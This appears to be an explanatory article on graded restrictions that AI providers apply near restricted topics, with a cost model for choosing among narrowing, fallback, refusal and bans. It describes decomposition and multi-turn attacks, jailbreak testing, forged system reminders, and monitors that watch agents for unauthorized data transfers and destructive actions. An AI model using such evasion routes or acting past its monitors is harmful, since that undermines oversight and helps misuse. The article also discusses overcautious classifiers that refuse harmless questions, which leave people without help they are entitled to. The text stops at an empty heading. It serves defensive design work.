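# Staged responses when a language model nears a restricted topic: narrowing, limiting linkage and pausing pathways instead of ending the session

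## What a staged response is and what it replaces

A staged response restricts an AI system's help in steps that run from full help to a complete stop. Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT answer questions and, when they run as agents, use tools to search the web, read files and run code. The companies behind them limit this help on certain subjects. When a conversation or task seems to be nearing one of those subjects, the simplest reaction is to decline the request or close the session. A staged response can instead remove part of the help and leave the rest. For example, the system might give less detail, pass the question to a weaker model, or suspend one tool while the others keep working.

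Restrictions come from the provider, the operator and the model's own training. The provider is the company that trains and runs the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. Training also leads the model to decline or trim some answers without any outside system being involved.

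OpenAI trained earlier ChatGPT models to judge the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse, according to its *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, released with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had already described a wider range of appropriate ways for a model not to comply, including clarifying questions, partial answers and disclaimers, though mostly for requests that were confused or unanswerable rather than dangerous.

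### Why restricted topics have no clean edge

A topic becomes restricted when a provider or operator decides to limit help with it, and the reasons vary. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits, among other things, weapons development, breaking into computer systems and the sexual exploitation of children. On its high-end Fable models, the company also runs automatic checks for offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and a narrow set of tasks in building large language models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The company checks for biology and cybersecurity because it fears catastrophe. Its reason for the check on building language models is commercial, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* cites the company's terms against developing competing models. Operators add their own limits. A bank, for example, may not want its assistant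 to give tax advice.

The limit is often on the level of detail more than the subject. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company will train models to give the public high-level insight into fields such as virology and genetic engineering while withholding step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting.

Many of these fields are dual-use, meaning that the same help serves legitimate and harmful purposes. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or making explosives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds two cases from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work that isolated toxic components of snake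 venom.

Researchers differ on whether a closer reading of the request can settle such cases. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects rules based on topic alone and proposes rating each prompt on several dimensions of the trade-off between attack and defence. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) holds that the right answer to a grey-zone request depends on who is asking and why, so a system needs trustworthy facts about the asker. The asker's level of access can greatly change how a model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under ordinary safeguards Astra, released in September 2026, completed 2.4% of test tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders.

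A provider still has to decide what to restrict, usually with a classifier. This is an automated detector, separate from the main model's own judgement, that scores requests, answers or actions for risk and flags those that seem risky. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that flagged almost every biology question, and in August 2026 replaced it with one trained on more detailed rules. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, so most of what the launch version had caught was material that Anthropic was later willing to allow. A flag is only a suspicion, and Anthropic states that meeting a block does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI tells users the same about its safety notices.

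### Where a flag can arise

A block can happen as early as the request. Anthropic runs its Fable classifiers on every request and on everything the model reads with it, including stored memory, search results, files and material from connected apps. A web page the user has never seen can therefore trigger a block.

Checking the answer catches harmful text that an innocent-looking question draws out. In higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI monitors the numerical patterns inside the model as it computes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, and then either resumes or ends there. All conversations also pass through two detectors. A fast classifier sorts messages by subject and passes on anything to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so a flag from it is hardly any evidence of harm. A slower reasoning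 model then determines which kind of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers.

When the model works as an agent, its actions need to be examined in context, since deleting a folder can be routine or ruinous depending on where it happens. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, for signs such as unauthorized transfers of sensitive data or destructive changes that the user did not request. This monitor targets misconduct by the model, while the paired detectors deal with misuse by users. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before it intervenes. For sensitive security work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises operators to review each proposed tool call before it runs, which lets them intervene in time but makes the agent wait.

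Some risks show only over many requests. OpenAI warns that a user can combine steps, each permissible alone, into a harmful workflow across sessions, accounts and tools. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* treats this as a decomposition attack, in which the attacker asks a string of mundane questions, one of them about viral surface proteins, instead of asking how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that creating a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained exchanges with an AI system, and so it looks for prolonged patterns instead of trying to block every dangerous question.

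Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes finding patterns across interactions by summarising each one and analysing the summaries. This can expose an automated influence operation whose individual posts look harmless. Flags based on such patterns can also affect unrelated requests. After a run of suspicious biology or cybersecurity requests, for example, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to every request from the account.

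### The stages in order

"Staged response" is a description of scattered practices, not an established standard. Researchers do not share a vocabulary for them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts answers into direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, partial compliance and full compliance, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses six categories for one of its tests, among them refusal with an alternative and compliance with a disavowal. Providers publish ladders too, but mostly for accounts. For its Gemini models, Google lists an email to the customer, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closure. OpenAI begins lower, with a delay to the answer while it runs additional checks. Put in one order, the measures look like this:

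| Stage | What it takes away | What still works | Who applies it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the limits | Nothing | Everything in scope | Model, provider or operator | Removal of any added instructions |
| Hold on one response | Time | The answer, if the check clears it | Provider | The check itself |
| Narrowing | Detail, or part of the request | General explanation and the safe parts of the task | Model; provider or operator through settings and instructions | A narrower request, or vetted access |
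| Fallback | The stronger model's ability | An answer from a less capable model | Provider; operator, where it configures the switch | The user switches back |
| Limit on linkage | The combining of separate requests, files or data sources | Each request or source by itself | Provider or operator | Permission to combine them again |
| Pause of one pathway | One tool, data source or kind of action | The conversation and the other tools | Provider or operator | A person's approval, or another stated condition |
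| Refusal | The answer to one request | The rest of the conversation | Model, or the provider's classifier | A changed request |
| Termination | The conversation or the agent's run | The account and new conversations | Model, provider or operator | Usually a fresh start |
| Account limits | Some models or capabilities, or volume of use | Ordinary use within the limits | Provider | Time without new flags, or a review |
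| Account suspension or ban | All ordinary use | Appeal, and often data export | Provider | The end of a fixed period, or a successful appeal |

Real products skip and combine rows, and the order of the middle rows is approximate, since a journalist may miss the search tool more than the stronger model. Several rows correspond to existing measures. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the text that governs Claude's behaviour in that conversation. It also built an option to disable Claude's computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse, because tests before launch suggested that the tool could help people send spam.

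How narrowly a provider can restrict access depends partly on the operator. OpenAI lets operators attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to their requests so that it can block one person. Without the identifier, the whole organisation may lose access after repeated problems. Whether a restriction can be reversed also varies. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI describes a loss of access that lasts seven days unless an appeal succeeds sooner, but it says in its general safety documentation that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

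### Refusal, classifier block, termination and ban

These can look alike to a user who gets no answer. When the model itself refuses, it writes an ordinary reply that declines the request. The conversation stays open, and the user can explain the purpose or ask for something else. Software that receives the reply gets no special signal that anything went wrong.

A classifier block comes from a detector separate from the model, and it can occur before the model has written anything or partway through a sentence. Anthropic's API gives the block the stop reason "refusal", which blurs the difference between a block and the model's own refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or to clear the history, because otherwise further messages will also be blocked. If a developer doesn't do this, the conversation seems to the user to have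 ended, although nobody has ended it. Resending the request to the same model seldom helps, but another model can often answer it.

Termination deliberately ends the conversation or the agent's run. In 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end abusive chats as a last resort. The user could open a new chat at once, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025).

An account ban affects every conversation the person has. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. Those figures are a poor measure of dangerous requests because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as registration from an unsupported location.

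### The case for stages and the case for a plain stop

One argument for staged responses is that they make false alarms less harmful. If most flagged users are harmless, a full stop leaves them with nothing because of the detector's mistake, whereas a partial measure still gives them something useful. This lets a provider use broader detectors. Anthropic says that by starting with a very broad biology classifier and sending flagged requests to a weaker model, it could release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise classifier. Partial help may also make a model's mistakes less severe. A model that can only comply or refuse gives a full answer when it misjudges a harmful request as safe. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained to give as much help as safety allows, with its refusal-trained predecessor o3, and found that GPT-5's unsafe answers were less severe.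 Both companies were testing their own products, but the mechanism is plausible.

One argument for a plain stop is that a partial answer still gives the asker something, and decomposition attacks work by collecting such pieces. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow them down. Each piece of partial help weakens that effect. With agents, a measure that waits for certainty may come after the damage is done. A stop is also easier to understand and test, since it has one threshold and the user knows that help has ended. Partial help can make this unclear. *Let Them Down Easy!* defines partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without saying that anything is missing. A user who receives one may assume it is the best the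 system can do. Even Anthropic, which has elaborate fallbacks, uses a plain stop for some requests. When someone tries to extract a Fable model's private reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request and offers no other model.

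## Choosing a stage from the likelihood of harm and the cost of each mistake

Whether a partial measure is better than stopping outright depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad each possible mistake would be. Decision theory has a rule for combining these, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### The rule and its condition

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful. Full help with a harmful request causes a loss H, and refusal of a harmless one causes a loss R. A middle stage, such as a narrower answer or a weaker model, causes a loss h if the request is harmful and r if it is harmless. Full help for a harmless user and refusal of a harmful one cost nothing. The expected losses are:

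| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Full help | pH |
| Middle stage | ph + (1 − p)r |
| Refusal | (1 − p)R |

Full help is best when p is near zero, and refusal is best when p is high. Without a middle stage, the system should switch between them where their losses are equal, at p = R/(H + R). At that crossing the better of the two options is at its worst, so a middle stage that is ever worth using is worth using there. Full help and refusal each lose HR/(H + R) at the crossing, while the middle stage loses (Rh + Hr)/(H + R). The middle stage therefore wins only if Rh + Hr is less than HR. Dividing by HR gives the condition:

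h/H + r/R < 1

Here h/H is the share of the harm that gets through the middle stage, and r/R is the share of the loss from a refusal that a harmless user still bears. A system that tossed a coin between full help and refusal would score exactly 1, since it would let through half the harm and impose half the loss. A middle stage has to do better than that by removing a larger share of the harm than of the usefulness.

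Suppose that helping with one harmful request is as bad as refusing a thousand harmless ones, so that H = 1,000 and R = 1. Suppose the middle stage lets through a tenth of the harm and is a fifth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, so that h = 100 and r = 0.2. Then h/H + r/R is 0.3, well below 1. The middle stage becomes better than full help when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed r/(H − h), which is 0.2/900, or a p of about 0.022%. Refusal becomes better than the middle stage when the odds exceed (R − r)/h, which is 0.8/100, or a p of about 0.79%. Without a middle stage, the model would switch from full help to refusal at a p of about 0.1%. The middle stage therefore handles some requests that would otherwise have received full help and some that would have been refused.

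### Rare harm and false alarms

These thresholds look very low, but harmful requests are also rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Those detection rates are realistic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version of Claude with early classifiers refused over 95% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), while refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points.

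Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 95 of them, along with about 50,000 harmless requests, so a flagged request has about a 0.19% chance of being harmful, which falls inside the middle stage's band. A second check, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, catches 90% of harmful requests and falsely flags 2% of harmless ones. If it also flags the request, the probability of harm rises to about 7.9%, because on average 85.5 of the roughly 1,085 requests flagged by both are harmful. The losses, in units of one harmless refusal, are as follows.

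| Situation | Chance of harm | Full help | Middle stage | Refusal | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Full help |
| Flag from the first check | 0.19% | 1.90 | 0.39 | 1.00 | Middle stage |
| Flags from both checks | 7.9% | 78.8 | 8.06 | 0.92 | Refusal |
| Flag from the first, cleared by the second | 0.019% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.00 | Full help, narrowly |

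In this example, the middle stage is the right response only until the second check returns a result. If that check caught 85% of harmful requests instead of 90%, 0.029% of the requests it cleared would still be harmful, and the middle stage would remain the best response to them.

These figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. Two classifiers with similar training may both misread the same question about vaccines, in which case the second flag adds little information. If the second check repeated more than about 21% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 2%, the chance of harm after two flags would stay below 0.79% and refusal would be premature. Detectors that work in different ways seem to share fewer mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared separate classifier models with a probe, a simple detector that reads the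 protected model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

The size of r depends on who is asking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The switch was absurd as a judgement of risk, but the writer lost little because a weaker model can explain protein well. A virologist who needs the stronger model for a hard problem loses far more, perhaps almost as much as from a refusal. A stage can therefore meet the condition for the average user but not for specialists, and a single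 value of r would hide this.

### What repeated attempts do to a stage

The value h = 100 applies to a single attempt. If it represents a one-in-ten chance that the middle stage gives a harmful user everything they wanted, 18 independent tries raise that chance to 85% and h to 850. The sum becomes 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05, so the middle stage is never the best response. It is better than full help only when p is above about 0.13%, but refusal is better than the middle stage once p is above about 0.09%.

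Real attempts are not independent. Partial answers probably make later attempts more effective, since a user who can see what is missing knows what to ask for next. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared single queries that stated a harmful aim with conversations in which a simulated user pursued that aim over several turns. All three models tested produced much more harmful material in the longer conversations, including models that seemed robust to the single query. A designer who estimates h from single requests will therefore set it too low.

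Refusals can also fail when a user keeps trying, although the cost model treats them as perfect. If a refused user eventually causes a loss k, the condition for using the middle stage becomes (h − k)/(H − k) + r/R < 1. Suppose the same 18 tries lead to a loss of 500 even under a policy of refusal. The sum is then 350/500 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the middle stage is again worth using over a narrow band. A fair test has to expose both policies to the same persistent user.

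### The quantities nobody has measured well

The least reliable estimates are those for H, h and the share of requests that are harmful. Providers can estimate R and r by watching what people do after a refusal or a weaker answer, such as giving up or cancelling a subscription. But they usually can't observe any harm that follows from an answer. Severity ratings like those OpenAI used to compare GPT-5 with o3 grade the text of an answer rather than its consequences.

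Flag rates do not measure how common harmful requests are, because they include false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every flag had been correct, 1 request in 2,000 would have been harmful, which is fifty times the rate in the example, but the true figure could be far lower.

Errors of this size change which stage to choose. If H and h are both ten times larger than in the example, both thresholds fall to about a tenth, and a request with a 0.19% chance of harm should be refused. If they are both ten times smaller, the lower threshold rises to about 0.22% and the same request should get full help. A tenfold error in the share of harmful requests has the same effect, since the chance of harm after one flag becomes either 1.9% or 0.019%. The condition h/H + r/R < 1 is less sensitive to such errors because it depends only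 on ratios, so a provider can have good reason to build a middle stage and still have little idea where to put its thresholds.

In practice a provider may start from an acceptable rate of refusals instead. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a similar approach, which limits how often a classifier may decline to decide. The provider then doesn't have to state a value for harm, but accepting a given number of false alarms to catch one more harmful request still implies a value for H relative to R.

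### From the reject option to graded alarms

The same idea appears in Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which analysed pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an unclear item. Engineers call this the reject option, but it corresponds to the middle stage here, not to a refusal. In the simplest version, every wrong answer has a cost of 1, every abstention has a cost of c, and the system abstains when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assumes that c is below 0.5, since otherwise guessing between two classes would be at least as good as abstaining. This limit on c is the condition above with H = R = 1 and h = r = c.

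Pauker and Kassirer derived the same three zones for medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a higher one, and test and act on the result in between. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this derivation leads doctors to test too little because it treats results as simply positive or negative, although many tests give graded ones. Classifiers also give graded scores, so a provider that turns the score into a yes or no before choosing a stage may undervalue further checks in the same way.

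Engineers also tried showing the grades to people. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants do a tracking task while also deciding whether a signal was present on a numerical display. A simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that these "likelihood alarm displays" could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the demands on it. One reason to use such displays is that people ignore alarms that are usually false, or respond to them slowly. In the example above, a human reviewer would see more than 500 false alarms for every true one.

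Later experiments weakly support the same conclusion. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a driving-simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones and made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings. Another simulation found that a three-level warning held visual attention better than a two-level one, but it had no single-stage warning for comparison. Both studies involved distracted drivers and a braking car ahead. They support giving a reviewer graded information, but have little bearing on what happens when a system gives a user a graded answer.

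In a closer parallel from robotics, *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a decision layer for robots that take instructions through a language model. The robot can carry out the instruction, ask a question or refuse. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking a question carries a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. In the notation used here, the sum is 2/20 + 1/4 = 0.35. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should act if the chance of danger is below about 5%, refuse if it is above 60%, and ask a question in between.

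In Derner's formulas, raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 lowers the threshold for asking from about 5% to 1% but leaves the threshold for refusing at 60%, so the robot asks more questions without refusing more often. This holds only if the question remains safe. With a restricted topic, h will often rise with H, because part of a more dangerous answer is usually more dangerous too, and then the threshold for refusing falls as well.

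Derner assigns a penalty of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction because the person may confirm it, and the extra 1 corresponds to a one-in-twenty chance that the robot then obeys. In the tests, a scripted reply told the robot to go ahead. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions under any of six model configurations, before or after the reply. A cheaper variant executed two, one of them after the reply.

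On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when the prompt stated the costs and left the choice to the model. It needed eleven model calls per decision and carried out only 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for a plain prompt. In unfamiliar settings, its advantage over the prompt that stated the costs was mostly not significant. More than a fifth of the household test instructions were unsafe, so the results are weak evidence of how well a system could set a threshold at 0.02%.

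### Getting a usable probability

The rule depends on an estimate of p, so a bad estimate can lead to a bad choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

Derner found a more basic problem with estimating a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and counting the answers. All ten answers agreed on between 74% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration, so the score was usually at one extreme or the other, which leaves hardly any room for a middle stage. With two of the six configurations, a version that relied on these votes alone never carried out a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote left too much doubt under its fitted settings. Adding the model's ratings of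 ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and fitting the combination to labelled examples, fixed this.

If a provider lets the model choose the stage, the provider can't see the threshold the model uses. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how confident different models had to be before they acted on their own instead of passing a decision to someone else. The implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen3.5 models by 25. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, sometimes in opposite directions within the same family. Switching to a larger model in the same family may therefore change when the system escalates, even if the operator changes no settings.

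Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made the threshold adjustable. They trained a small Llama model to begin each refusal with a special marker. The system refuses if the marker's probability exceeds a threshold, which the operator can change without retraining. With separate markers for five kinds of request, they could switch off refusals for most kinds with little effect on the others. Separate settings matter because H varies so much between topics. A threshold that suits questions about nerve agents would be far too strict for tax advice. A second, lower threshold on the same probability could trigger a middle stage.

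### Cheap checks that lead to costly ones

A check can itself serve as a middle stage. Suppose the system holds a flagged request, runs the second check from the example, and then either refuses or helps in full. The check misses 10% of the harm, so h is 10% of 1,000, or 100. It wrongly refuses 2% of harmless users, so r is 0.02 plus the loss from delay and computing. Without that added loss, the expected loss for a request with a 0.19% chance of harm is 0.21, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary middle stage. The second check is worth running if delay and computing add less than about 0.18 of the loss from refusing a harmless user. For any check of this kind, h/H is its miss rate and r/R is its false-alarm rate plus the loss from delay and computing as a fraction of R, so the condition requires only that the check beat chance by enough to outweigh that added loss.

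Running a compute-intensive check on every request would waste most of that compute, so engineers put a lighter check in front of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design, called a cascade, to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images. In that work, a lightweight layer quickly dismissed the great majority of negative examples and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

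Anthropic's version starts with the probe, which needs almost no extra computing because it uses numbers the model has already computed. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this on live traffic for a month without letting it act on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges the probe flagged. A system that refused everything the probe flagged would have been unusable. The probe can be wrong about nearly every exchange it flags because a flag only triggers another check. The full system used 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of classifiers had needed.

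OpenAI's fast classifier only sorts by subject, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of an actual attack. In both designs, a harmful request that the first layer misses never reaches the second, which takes more computation, so the first layer has to flag requests even on weak evidence. Attackers hired to break Anthropic's system spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

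### Evidence that builds, and when to relax

Odds make it easy to combine evidence. Each new piece multiplies the odds of harm by its rate among harmful requests divided by its rate among harmless ones. The first flag in the example multiplied the odds by 95/0.5, or 190, and the second by 90/2, or 45.

Weaker signs can accumulate in the same way. Suppose the odds that a conversation is harmful start at 1 in 100,000, and each turn contains a hint that is three times as common in harmful conversations. After three turns the odds pass the threshold for the middle stage, and after seven they pass the threshold for refusal. The calculation treats the hints as independent, which they rarely are. Seven questions about poisons from a nurse on a toxicology ward reflect one fact about the nurse's job, and a system that counts them as seven separate pieces of evidence will refuse to help.

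A better approach is to judge the conversation as a whole. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that searches the history for role-play set-ups, growing sensitivity and earlier turns that form steps towards a harmful goal. It also checks each answer, because a partly helpful answer is rarely a violation in itself but can show where the conversation is heading. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the traces of harmfulness inside models became more consistent and easier to separate as an attack went on, but often did not match the traces left by single prompts. A detector built only on single prompts may therefore miss the traces of a multi-turn attack. Combining signals from separate conversations raises further problems of identity and privacy.

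Waiting has some value if more evidence is on its way. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studied when a model partway through an answer should hand the task to someone else. In its simulation, a rule that ignored what the system would soon learn handed tasks over too readily at the start. The same logic favours a mild restriction early in a conversation if waiting would do little harm, which is not the case when an agent is about to delete a database.

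If a score hovers around a single threshold, the system will switch back and forth between the strong and weak models from one message to the next. The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold for tightening than for relaxing. In the example, the system could move to the middle stage when the chance of harm rises above 0.03% and return to full help only when it falls below 0.015%. The losses of the two stages are nearly equal near the point where they cross, so staying in the wrong stage adds at most about 0.07 of the loss from a harmless refusal per request. The gap between the thresholds also makes it harder for someone to lower the score with a few innocent questions and then resume asking about the restricted topic.

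*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which software agents reverse a decision only if the change brings some minimum improvement. In control theory, such a rule can keep a switching system stable by making it stay longer in each state, but according to the paper, nobody has established the necessary assumptions for agents. Too wide a gap would also leave a harmless user under restriction long after the reason for it had passed.

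### Judging the request by its purpose or its content

This doesn't settle what should count as evidence of harm. Users often state a purpose, and models respond to it. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes two prompts that asked for the same actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to hold passwords, copying them and wiping the access logs. The prompts differed only in their openings. Three leading models refused the one that opened by stating a malicious aim and complied with the other.

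*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, from Irregular, proposes ignoring a request's stated purpose and rating its technical content on five dimensions. Experts wrote and rated prompts, then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They revised the dimensions until they found no more obvious pairs. The dimensions fit fairly well with choosing a stage from the likelihood of harm and the seriousness of each mistake.

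| Dimension | What it measures | Place in the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | H |
| Offensive risk | Likely and worst-case harm if the attack succeeds | H |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer supplies | H, and also R |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | R |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | R in total, and weakly p |

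The ratings can separate requests that look alike. One prompt asks how to make a program start automatically when a user logs in to Windows, and another asks how to make one start when a Cisco network device boots. Three standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. Irregular's experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, fairly simple and quite common, and the Cisco request as medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

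A provider then turns the ratings into a policy. The strictest of Irregular's three example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It blocks a request to review and harden a company's domain-name settings, which the other two allow. Irregular recommends none of the three, and expects the strictest to block a lot of useful defensive work.

Ignoring stated purpose altogether seems to go too far. A reassuring explanation is weak evidence, because an attacker can type it as easily as anyone else. An admission of malicious intent is stronger evidence, because few harmless users say they are stealing passwords. The three models were right to refuse the prompt that stated a malicious aim, but wrong to comply with the same request once the admission was removed. The content of a request should therefore set the starting point, and a stated purpose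 should be able to tighten the response but hardly ever loosen it. Verified facts about the user, such as a confirmed role at a security firm, can reasonably do both.

The ratings depend on judgement. Irregular calls the labels for expected frequency highly subjective because experts draw on their own workplaces, and its annotators also disagreed about how much skill some tasks require. The framework cannot yet assign ratings automatically. It also assesses each prompt separately, which makes it vulnerable to decomposition attacks.

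Irregular's example policies only allow or refuse requests, though it mentions partial answers as a possible extension. Partial answers could fit along its scale for offensive contribution, which runs from checking a private codebase for syntax errors, through scanning it for security flaws and writing exploits for them, to finding targets and attacking them. For a request near the top of the scale, the system could scan for flaws and explain how to fix them, but leave out the exploits. Irregular also suggests treating advice and execution separately, so a provider could let the model explain a step without letting an agent carry it out.

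## Restating the limits to the user and to the model

The mildest stage is to restate what is in scope, either to the user, as a sentence or a question, or to the model, as extra instructions that the user may never see. Both forms are easy to apply but offer little protection, because a restatement works only if the user or the model acts on it.

### What to tell the user

A restatement helps most when someone approaches a limit without knowing it exists. A customer who asks a bank's assistant about savings accounts may go on to ask how to pay less tax on the interest. The assistant can explain the account, mention that it doesn't give tax advice and suggest an accountant, with no need for a warning.

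The product around the model can also show the message. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner that pointed people looking for election information to sources such as TurboVote. The banner doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it can't correct a wrong date in the model's answer.

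A clarifying question is worth asking only if different replies would lead to different help. "Is this for a legitimate purpose?" isn't, because everyone knows to say yes. "Do you need to detect this malware or recover files from it?" is better. An attacker who lies gets instructions for recovering files, which are of little use in an attack.

According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the instructions for the company's own apps, Claude should try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. Near a restricted topic, that would mean answering the plainly safe part first and then asking about the rest, so that a harmless user gets some help without having to clarify first.

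Deciding how much to reveal about the limit is harder. When Claude declines or limits help for child-safety reasons, Anthropic wants it to state the principle but not which cues it noticed or where the limit is, because those details would teach people how to reframe the request. But a user who doesn't know where the limit is can't keep to it. A reasonable compromise is to say what help is available and what kind is off limits, without revealing the words that triggered the detector. For a limit such as the bank's, where evasion does little damage, the assistant can simply state the rule.

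Suppose a user has been asking how a certain ransomware program works, and the questions are moving towards its code. A good restatement would be:

> I can explain how this ransomware spreads and help you check whether your backups would survive it. I can't write or modify its code. Has it already reached your machines, or are you preparing in case it does?

A bad one would be:

> Our system detected the words "encrypt" and "persistence" in your message. Creating malware is a serious crime. Please confirm that your purpose is legitimate before we continue.

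The bad version reveals the cues, accuses someone who is probably harmless and implies that answering "yes" will unlock the rest. It also omits what help is available. Users can't tell from either message that the system has already restricted something. Informing them of that requires a different kind of notice.

### Response steering, step by step

Anthropic uses the term "response steering" for changing, in real time, how Claude interprets and responds to a prompt. Suppose a user asks for a program that sends one message to 50,000 addresses and changes the sender's address each time. Several classifiers, which are themselves Claude models with special prompts or training, look for different kinds of harm while the main conversation continues. The one for spam flags the request. Software then adds a prepared text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along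 with the user's messages. The text might read:

> This may be a request for bulk spam, but the flag could be mistaken. Help with mailings to people who signed up. Do not write code that disguises the sender or avoids spam filters.

The restated limits change the next answer because they are now part of the input from which the model computes every word. Its training, knowledge and tools stay the same. Claude might write a mailing program with an unsubscribe link and leave out the changing addresses. If the software later removes the restated limits, no restriction remains, although the earlier exchange is still in the conversation and may influence later answers.

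The Fable 5.1 instructions list six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may send when a classifier fires or some other condition is met, including a cyber warning, an intellectual-property reminder and a reminder for long conversations. Anthropic attaches the long-conversation reminder to the user's own message, so a user could forge one by typing something that looks official. To guard against this, Anthropic has a rule that its real reminders never reduce Claude's restrictions. Claude therefore has reason to suspect any reminder that loosens its limits, and users gain nothing by forging one that tightens them.

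### How long a reminder lasts

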